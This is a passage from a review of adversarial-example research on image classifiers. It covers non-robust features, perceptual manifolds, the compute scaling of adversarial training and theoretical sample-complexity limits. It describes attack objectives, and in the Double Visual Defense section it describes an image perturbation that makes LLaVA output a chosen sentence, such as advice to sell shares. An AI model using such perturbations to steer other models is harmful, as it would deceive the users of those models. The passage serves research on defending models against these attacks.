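In a variant, the new label was random instead of the next on the list, and accuracy on true labels rose to 63.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the random version reached 87.9% and the shifted version 64.4%. The shifted version is better evidence despite its lower scores, because a network that relied on its visible clues would give the wrong answer. With random labels, the attack can slightly strengthen a visible clue to the new label, so a network might learn a little from what people can see.

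These results also suggest why an attack on one network often fools another. If the faint patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabeled images and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

People may have some ability to see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the label a machine would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images, but the study did not use the images from the 2019 experiments.

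### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack doesn't have to use such patterns. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design, each from a different random start. An ordinary attack changes the image so as to lower the target network's loss on the wrong label. His attack also kept the other ten networks' loss on the correct label low:

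minimise L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

Nakkiran's attack has to fool its target without fooling ten other networks, so it can't use a pattern they all share and must find a weakness peculiar to the target. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as PGD. But its images fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD's.

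He then repeated the mislabeling experiment with his own images. The new network gave 2.5% of normal photographs their true labels and 75.9% the shifted labels. It had learned only from what the pictures visibly showed, not from the changes the attack made.

In his comparison run with PGD at 8/255, the network trained on PGD's images gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%. The true-label rate was still well above chance, so the network learned something from the faint patterns, but it learned more from the visible shapes. In the original experiment, which limited the overall length of the change, the network learned more from the faint patterns. How strongly networks favor these patterns therefore depends on the kind of change the attacker makes.

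Nakkiran also built a problem in which no faint pattern exists. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple rule can still tell the two kinds of image apart after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images for 20 passes, until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass was robust. To memorise the wrong labels, the first network had to change its answer sharply between nearly identical images.

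### Two worlds and what each asks of training

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* by describing two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit flaws in the model that are unrelated to how real images differ. In World 2, they exploit patterns that help the model classify real images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had found World 1 examples and said they had never meant to rule these out. They had claimed that World 2 examples exist too, so a network would remain vulnerable even if every flaw were removed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not fool other networks and that other networks learned nothing from them, as one would expect if attacks transfer because of shared patterns.

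The usual precautions against overfitting, such as cleaner labels, more examples and stopping training earlier, should work in World 1, as stopping early did with the black and white squares. Nobody would need to train against attacks. Model editing is also most likely to work in World 1, since removing an accidental flaw should not reduce accuracy.

In World 2 those measures leave the problem in place, because the faint patterns are part of what makes the classifier accurate. More ordinary data might even help the network learn them better. The training objective has to change so that relying on these patterns no longer reduces the loss. Adversarial training does this directly, because a pattern that the attack can reverse no longer helps the network classify its training images. If World 2 is right, a network that gives up useful clues should also make more mistakes on normal images, and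 in the table above adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%. An editor or an image cleaner that removed the same clues should cause a similar drop.

Both worlds seem to describe real networks. Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to avoid the shared patterns, while ordinary PGD used them by default, so World 2 probably matters more against everyday attacks. But a network trained to ignore every shared pattern would still have its own flaws. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training will be enough at any scale. It is a much weaker reason to doubt adversarial training, which penalises mistakes from either world.

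The faint patterns may matter less outside standard classification. Li and colleagues trained networks on the "robust" and "non-robust" images in four ways, using labels, matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, compared with using a network trained on normal images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, training on the robust images gave 0.791 of normal performance, and training on the non-robust images gave 0.307. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design.

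Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This suggests that the training task affects which patterns a network learns, though it doesn't refute the 2019 account of classifiers trained on labels, where the shortcuts work. Li and colleagues propose adversarial training on several tasks at once. Changing the task without also training on attacked images is unlikely to be enough, because the networks they trained on normal images had almost no robustness under any of the methods they report.

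### How much of image space a network calls a cat

In their March 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for that class. Most of these inputs look nothing like photographs, so the researchers have to generate them. They start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes a set threshold. They repeat this with new noise up to a million times to sample the manifold.

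They measure the sample's dimension in two ways. The *participation ratio* asks how many directions the images spread out in:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 3. If they vary by 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

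The second measure compares each image's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second neighbour is typically twice as far as the first on a line, but under 4% farther in 20 dimensions, and the gap keeps shrinking as the dimension rises. This method needs very dense samples, so for networks it gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

The manifolds of a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10, or a dimension of about 24 by the neighbour method. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's manifolds had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and the photographs had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension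 had only two distinguishable settings, there would be about a million possible images with 20 dimensions, while the number possible with 3,060 would have over 900 digits.

To connect this with attacks, they model a manifold as a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions inside an image space with *D*, and estimate its squared distance from a random image:

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(d/6) − R } )²

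*R* is the typical width of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these directions, the coordinates of the random image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent random values between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. The first term is therefore 3,052/6, or about 509, at d = 20, and 12/6, or 2, at d = 3,060. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of about 3. Based on the first term alone, this attacker could move almost any image onto a manifold with 3,060 dimensions, but a manifold with 20 dimensions would be far out of reach.

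The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and found a clear trend in that direction, although none of them had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Lower-dimensional manifolds also lay farther from random images, as predicted.

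Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds still had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio and at least 150 by the neighbour method. In a few of these networks' classes, though, the search turned noise into images a person could recognise. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise.

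### Does high dimension cause the failures?

The trend across the 18 networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could explain it. Adversarial training makes a network respond less sharply to small changes, which raises robust accuracy and could also lower the measured dimension, even if the dimension has no effect on robustness. The obvious experiment is to lower the dimension by some other means and see whether robustness improves, but the 2026 paper does not include it.

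The measurement also overlaps with what it is meant to explain. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the sampled images are still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. A high ratio may therefore largely reflect the network's vulnerability to small changes.

The comparison with people is uneven too. It counts every input the network would accept, but for people it counts only photographs from a dataset. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing or through a layer of static. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change in any of the 3,072 directions, so strictly the human set has all 3,072 dimensions as well. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the comparison is made, although networks are confident about images that mean nothing to people either way.

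The causal argument depends mostly on the ellipsoid model, which is rough. Its second term vanishes only if the ellipsoid is wide enough. If the ellipsoid is tiny, the two terms add up to a squared distance of 512 whatever the dimension, so a high-dimensional manifold can still be far from everything. The model also fits the robust networks badly. The network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Even for frogs, the first term gives a squared distance of about 9, three times the squared distance an attacker can cover at 8/255, yet the network still fails on more than half of attacked images. One reason is that an attacker only has to make a wrong label score highest, which takes a smaller change than making the network confident in it.

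An earlier study that shares two authors with the 2026 paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), complicates matters further. It measured dimension by searching for confident images within random slices of image space. A slice reliably meets a set only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, just as a straight line through a room will usually hit a large sheet but miss a thread. If slices of 20 dimensions are enough to find a confident "cat", the cat manifold has about 3,052 dimensions (3,072 minus 20). These searches started from photographs and also gave more than 3,000 dimensions for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, so starting from noise is not the only reason for the high figure.

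But Fort and colleagues found that better networks had higher dimensions. The dimension rose with more training images and wider networks. Networks with higher dimensions were also more robust to random noise and other common distortions, while networks trained on shuffled labels, which could not classify new images at all, had lower dimensions. Fort and colleagues did not measure robustness to attack, so the two studies don't contradict each other outright. Together they suggest that more ordinary training data widens the range of images a network accepts and adversarial training narrows it. That would fit with ordinary training failing to stop attacks, but it also means that low dimension is not a sign of good perception in general.

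In the 2022 study, averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks raised accuracy and lowered the dimension of the manifolds without using any attacks. The dimension fell further as more networks were added. Measuring how well such groups of networks resist adaptive attacks would be an easy test of the 2026 theory.

Salvatore and colleagues see their account as a rival to the one based on non-robust features, because robust networks compress the whole manifold rather than only ignoring particular patterns. But the two accounts are hard to separate. If a faint pattern is enough to make a network classify an image as a cat, the network will give that label to almost anything with the pattern added, including noise. Learning to ignore thousands of such patterns would therefore shrink the manifold.

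Both sides of the wider dispute can cite these results. Supporters of more adversarial training can point out that it has already reduced the dimension from about 3,060 to about 250, even though nobody was aiming for that. Others can reply that 250 is still more than ten times the figure for photographs after a decade of work, and that a method designed to reduce the dimension might do better. The theory gives less support to filtering out strange inputs. A filter could easily reject the noise-like images that make up most of a network's manifold, but attackers send photographs with small changes.

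### Are more human-like models more robust?

If adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch between machine and human perception, models whose perception is closer to people's should be harder to fool. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 144 image models on 105 benchmarks and attacked each model with AutoAttack. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, and others compare its choices and mistakes with people's. A third group measures performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising blurred or low-contrast pictures.

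Average scores predicted little of the variation in robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.25/255, similarity to human behaviour explained 5.7% of that variation, similarity to brain recordings 9.4%, and engineering performance 19.4%. At 1/255, the figures were 0.0%, 2.9% and 2.3%, and none was statistically significant.

Some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness. Models whose responses to texture were more like the visual cortex's tended to be more robust, as did models that went by an object's shape when its shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues suggest training models to score well on these measures. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, however, a few correlations will look strong by chance. The most robust models also had similar benchmark scores, but the collection included adversarially trained models, and a shared training method could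 produce both the similar scores and the robustness.

The budgets were also small, at most a quarter of the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, because Hoak and colleagues wanted the models' scores to vary instead of all being zero. They left out seven models with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Earlier work reported that such models were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that hidden gradients inflated those results.

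The study doesn't refute Salvatore and colleagues, because the benchmarks test models on images that researchers chose, while a perceptual manifold includes images that nobody would think to choose. A model could match people's responses to every benchmark image and still classify a patch of static as a cat with high confidence. The study does count against the simpler hope that making models more human-like in general will make them robust as a side effect.

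## How far have more data and compute taken adversarial training?

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% in 2018 to about 74% in 2024. Larger networks and far more training images explain much of the rise, but each further point requires much more compute than the last. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

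### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average (E) of that worst-case loss over the training images. PGD only approximates the worst change, so the network learns to resist attacks about as strong as the ones it trained against.

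This objective uses only attacked images, so nothing in it directly rewards the network for getting normal ones right. Many later networks use a loss called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack has moved them. The first term penalises mistakes on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack. A larger β puts more weight on robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy.

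Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked copy. Mądry and colleagues' loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With β set to 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the TRADES loss is 1.24, the sum of 0.11 for the clean image and 1.13 for the change in probabilities between the two images. Most of the loss therefore penalizes that change. The second term doesn't use the label, so researchers can compute it on unlabeled images.

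### Why it costs about nine times as much

An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to get an answer and backward once to get the gradients for the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, so the step costs as much as three forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the same work for a training step with a ten-step attack and TRADES:

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
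|---|---|
| Answer on the clean image, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each forward once and back to the pixels | 20 |
| Answers on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both images to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Each attack step takes only two passes because it needs gradients for the pixels but not the weights. Even so, the attack accounts for most of the total, which is nine times the compute of ordinary training. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' simpler loss would reduce the total to about 23 passes. These totals are per image, before any increase in the number of images or the size of the network.

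### The CIFAR-10 record

The 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 came from a network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Researchers then added more images, partly because theory suggests that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. RobustBench lists a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, which also learned from unlabeled images, at 59.53%. By October 2020, a larger network trained with extra real images had reached 65.88%.

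Researchers then turned to synthetic images. In March 2021 a network trained with them, but with no extra real photographs, scored 64.58%. By 2023 researchers were using up to 50 million synthetic images, and the record was 70.69%. A change in the network's design raised it to 71.07%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a network of 366 million weights and 300 million different synthetic images, some of which they used twice.

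A modified version of that network holds the present record. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a filter to networks that had already been adversarially trained. The filter sits before each activation function, the step that shapes a layer's output, and replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. This raised the CIFAR-10 record to 75.28%, but the gain came from editing the model rather than from training. The filter's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero, which can hinder attacks that rely on gradients. AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients, but an adaptive attack would be a better test.

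The record was unchanged two years later. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, none newer than 2024, and the edited network was still first. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the unedited network first, apparently without counting the edited one.) A leaderboard depends on what researchers submit, so the absence of newer models may reflect declining interest in CIFAR-10 as well as a lack of progress.

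Robust networks are still less accurate than conventional ones on normal images. The top robust network classifies 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best conventional network. Some of that difference comes from using different designs. Bunzel compared robust networks with conventional ones of the same design or, in more than half of the comparisons, a related design, and found an average gap of 7.6 points. The losses are larger on harder datasets. The best robust ImageNet network has 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.8% clean accuracy, whereas the best conventional network reaches 91.0% clean accuracy.

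### A formula for the returns to scale

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used enough data and computing power. They trained eight networks from the WideResNet family, with 6 million to 316 million weights. Three image generators, run at different settings, supplied training images at seven levels of quality. Most networks saw each image only once, so the results showed how much a new image helped. The datasets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, and the project took more than 200 training runs.

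They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Zero means a perfect match. Their datasets ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. They then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E′ is the loss that remains however large they get. Worse images raise E′ and reduce the share of the loss that more images can remove. The formula also predicted the results for two image sets that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

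A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a network with 366 million weights trained on 500 million images of the best available quality, the two formulas give about 74%, close to the record run's result. With ten times as many weights and images, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, they give 78%. A second hundredfold increase in computing gives 80%, and a third gives 82%. The ceiling with these images is about 84%. Perfect synthetic images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the ceiling to about 90%.

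Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect images. That is about a billion times as many as their record run used, and would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. They conclude that more efficient methods are needed because scale alone is impractical.

The estimate of the compute needed for further gains looks more secure than the estimated ceiling on accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler power law with no floor on loss. For one of their better image sets, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% accuracy. The main formula predicts 0.61, or about 80%, and has a floor of 0.56. The plateau therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, and the experiments used far too little compute to show which one is right. Under either formula,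 the next few points of accuracy would take a great deal of compute.

The formula indicated that the previous record-holder had too many weights for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the previous record. When the synthetic images are good, the best use of extra computing is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

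### When the picture no longer matches its label

The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. To find out whether people would do better, three members of Bartoldson's team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of those images. They chose among the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, but were not told which images had changed most. The three people later classified the original versions too, and were on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than on the attacked ones.

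If people had labeled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. This figure is the basis for the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but it isn't an exact count of such images, because people also mislabeled some of the originals, which are only 32 pixels wide. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four participants, or one with high confidence, gave the right label. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid.

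In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, the attack had added features of a different animal, so that a horse looked like a dog. The rest were mostly too unclear to identify.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. More than a quarter of the network's errors therefore come from flaws in the test. The other 1,902 errors are on images that at least some participants could recognise, so most of the gap between the network and people is real.

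Three people from one research team is a very small sample. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily, which would make the standard test less fair as networks improve. The formula's 90% ceiling matches the 90% estimate for people, which suggests a link, but both numbers are too uncertain to show that invalid images cause the ceiling.

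The same problem may occur during training. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack used in training to a test image of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Removing any such images from training might help.

### What ordinary training gains from scale

Most of the largest vision models have had no adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 such models, which had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change:

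- random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness
- two types of semi-transparent geometric pattern laid over the picture
- objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of familiar objects

The attacks used no gradients and could change an image by any amount, as long as a person could still recognise the object. The researchers measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had got right, and averaged the results over the six kinds. This average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

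If each tenfold increase in training images lowers the attack success rate by 3.2 points, cutting it from 30% to 20% would take about 1,500 times as many images. A model trained on 22 billion images would need more than 30 trillion. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate lines for data collected automatically from the web and for other data. Extending the lines to a success rate of zero gave 7.65 quadrillion web images, or 263 trillion of the others. Model size looks far more encouraging, since the same ten-point drop would need less than six times as many weights. But a success rate can't fall below zero, so the line for model size has to flatten somewhere, and it would be unwise to rely on its estimate that the rate would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, only twelve times the size of the largest model in the study.

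Larger models also tend to have more training data, so each of these slopes includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points in the attack success rate, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. This probably understates the effect of data, because some of their models that differ mainly in training data show larger gaps. The attack success rate was 25.4% for a version of BEiTv2 trained on 1.2 million images and 20.1% for one trained on about 14 million. In the CLIP family, which learns from images paired with captions, going from 400 million to 2.5 billion images cut the rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. Both comparisons suggest a drop of at least three points per tenfold increase in data when the kind of data stays similar.

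The type of data mattered a lot. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models of about the same size came close, but they were trained on 155 times as many images, all taken from the web. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that poorly matched captions and other noise make web images less useful. DINOv2 also learns without captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

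Curating training data can also reduce robustness. One CLIP model was trained on two billion images selected by a quality filter. It performed well under colour changes, but its failure rate under the heaviest circular pattern was 87.7%, the highest of four CLIP models of the same size. The researchers suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Training data probably needs to include awkward pictures to make a model robust, but a filter that selects clear pictures would discard them.

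None of this shows that ordinary scale protects against attacks that search for a model's weaknesses. The study applied the same changes to every model and didn't look for the worst one for each, so its success rates are weak evidence of how the models would fare against attacks like PGD. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, had 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under a gradient-based attack at 4/255. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues) found more modest progress. Models with better ImageNet accuracy took larger changes to fool, but those changes had less to do with the parts of a picture people rely on. Adversarial training made the changes needed both larger and more closely related to those parts.

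### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether a network trained against one kind of change learns to handle others. They took three copies of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and trained them further on ImageNet with a faint geometric pattern added to half of the images. They then tested the networks on patterns that they hadn't seen.

Retraining protected the networks well against patterns with new shapes. Patterns of five-sided and twenty-sided figures fooled the original ResNet50 38.7% and 46.8% of the time, but they fooled none of the retrained copies more than 16% of the time. Rotating the pattern or making it more opaque also did little harm. In a ten-class test with a more opaque pattern, one retrained copy scored 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the original and more than 93% for people. But the protection didn't extend to patterns in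 new colours.

Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes seems to carry over better, at least to other tiny changes. Attacks are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel value, but the limit can instead apply to the overall length of the change or to the sum of the absolute changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks only against attacks with the per-pixel limit. Changes to the training method and the network's first layers improved robustness to those attacks, and even more so to the two unseen kinds. In another project, a giant vision model trained against attacks on about a billion web images beat the previous ImageNet robustness records for all three kinds of limit by 11.4 to 14.2 points.

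Adversarial training can also protect against attacks somewhat stronger than those used in training. *Double Visual Defense* tests LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 to make the model produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell shares. They succeeded every time against ordinary LLaVA, but only twice in 60 attempts against a version trained against attacks of up to 8/255.

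These three types of tiny change are closely related, and a network that resists all of them could still fail on a patterned overlay or a shift in colour. This is a problem for training as a complete remedy, because the trainer has to choose which attacks to train against, and nobody can list in advance every change that wouldn't fool a person.

### Can better methods shift the curve?

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling formula to one family of networks, one loss and one kind of attack, so it describes only one way of training. They expected better algorithms, network designs and image generators to improve on the results it predicts. Optimists can point out that the field has kept finding such improvements. A new network design added 0.4 points to the 2023 record, and a better balance between the number of weights and the number of training images added 0.9 without extra compute.

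Better synthetic images have less room to help on CIFAR-10. According to the formula, replacing the best generator in the study with a perfect one would raise the ceiling by about six points. But this estimate applies to generators that imitate CIFAR-10 as it is, and researchers might do better with images designed to correct a network's mistakes.

The evidence for better algorithms is promising but less settled. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of the images in each training step, favouring those the network could barely tell apart from another class. Their network reached 40.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, which is 22% less, although they describe the reduction as nearly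 twofold.

Their test may have been too weak to support the comparison. A conventionally trained network kept 11.55% accuracy under their attack, whereas a strong attack at this budget normally reduces accuracy to almost zero, and they report no AutoAttack results. Their robust accuracies are also well below the 47% from 2018.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which images matter. When they weakened the training attack on images that the network only just classified correctly, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy could improve. Weakening the attack on the other images did serious damage. Some of the conflict may come from how the two groups chose borderline images, since Ye and colleagues also included images that the network had narrowly misclassified. Both groups used fairly small networks, so it is unclear how much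 either method would help in a training run of record size.

The most impressive recent result comes from large pretrained vision models. Because training CLIP is already expensive, earlier researchers took the finished model and trained it against attacks briefly, using ImageNet. The two leading methods of this kind are TeCoA and FARE. *Double Visual Defense* describes a version called ΔCLIP, which faced attacks from the start of its training on about a billion web images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks at 4/255:

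| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Car models, attacked | Satellite photos, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP's 60.0% is close to the leaderboard's 62.12% for ImageNet, although ΔCLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels. It also kept nearly all of ordinary CLIP's clean accuracy. The brief methods resisted attacks fairly well on ImageNet, which they had trained on, but badly on most other images. These results are good evidence that varied data makes robustness more general.

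The researchers saved compute by doing most of the training on small images with a two-step attack. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, training with two steps takes a little over twice the usual compute, not nine times. The researchers moved to larger images and up to four attack steps only near the end. The whole run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

The comparison somewhat favors ΔCLIP, because it is a larger network than its rivals and an ordinary CLIP of its size would probably have had higher clean accuracy. The researchers also tested only 1,000 images per dataset and used only the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack, so the scores might be lower under the full AutoAttack. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a rise from 12.7% to 88.0% on cars.

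ΔCLIP still did poorly on the satellite photographs, even after training on a billion varied images. It classified only 5.0% of them correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classified 37.8% correctly, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP.

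## Are there limits that no amount of training can pass?

Bartoldson and colleagues' ceilings of about 84% and 90% come from a curve they fitted to experiments, so a better training method could raise them. Theorists have looked for limits that no method could exceed. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so theorists prove their theorems about simpler data. How much we can learn about real networks from a theorem depends mostly on its assumptions.

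### How many examples does robustness take?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of random "images". In the simplest version, each value in an image averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with so much random noise that any single value reveals little about the class.

Suppose each image has 3,072 values and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. One labeled image is enough to build an accurate classifier. The learner uses the image's own values as the weights in a weighted sum, reversing their signs if the image belongs to the second class. Most of each weight is noise, but over 3,072 values the noise tends to cancel while the signal adds up, and the classifier gets about 98% of new images right. An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change based on the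 sign of its weight. The effects of the changes then add up instead of cancelling, even though the weights are mostly noise, and accuracy falls to about 1%. If the learner averages 25 labeled images instead, the noise in the weights shrinks fivefold, and accuracy under the same attack rises above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues set the noise near the highest level at which one example still gives good ordinary accuracy. They proved that robustness then takes a number of examples that grows roughly as

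n ≈ ε² · √d

where *d* is the number of values in an image. The formula leaves out constants and a possible factor of log *d*. With far fewer examples, every learning method does about as badly under attack as one that always gives the same answer. The square root is about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and 388 for ImageNet's 150,528. These are not estimates of how many photographs anyone needs, because of the missing constants and the ε². The useful part is the growth: four times as many pixels take twice as many examples.

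This limit applies to learning from too little data, and real networks show signs of it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust accuracy on test images resisted nearly all attacks on its training images. It had overfitted, although networks of that kind rarely overfit much in ordinary training.

How many extra examples robustness requires also depends on the data. In a second model, every value is exactly +1 or −1. Classifiers that use a weighted sum still need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, since a small change can't flip a sign. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robust training on them.

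The extra examples don't need labels either. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) returned to the two-class model and let a classifier trained on a few labeled images guess the labels of many others. Some guesses were wrong, but averaging over enough images still recovered the right weights. The learner needed only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires, and the total number of images rose by no more than a constant factor. If half the unlabeled images had nothing to do with the task, the learner needed twice as many relevant ones.

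Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabeled images to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under their attacks rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra images. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only when the network also trained against attacks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion and reported that unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labeled ones did.

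Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in simple models of this kind, extra examples can widen the difference in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. Whether the gap later shrinks depends on the model and on how much the attacker can change the input.

### The 2026 result that seems to say the opposite

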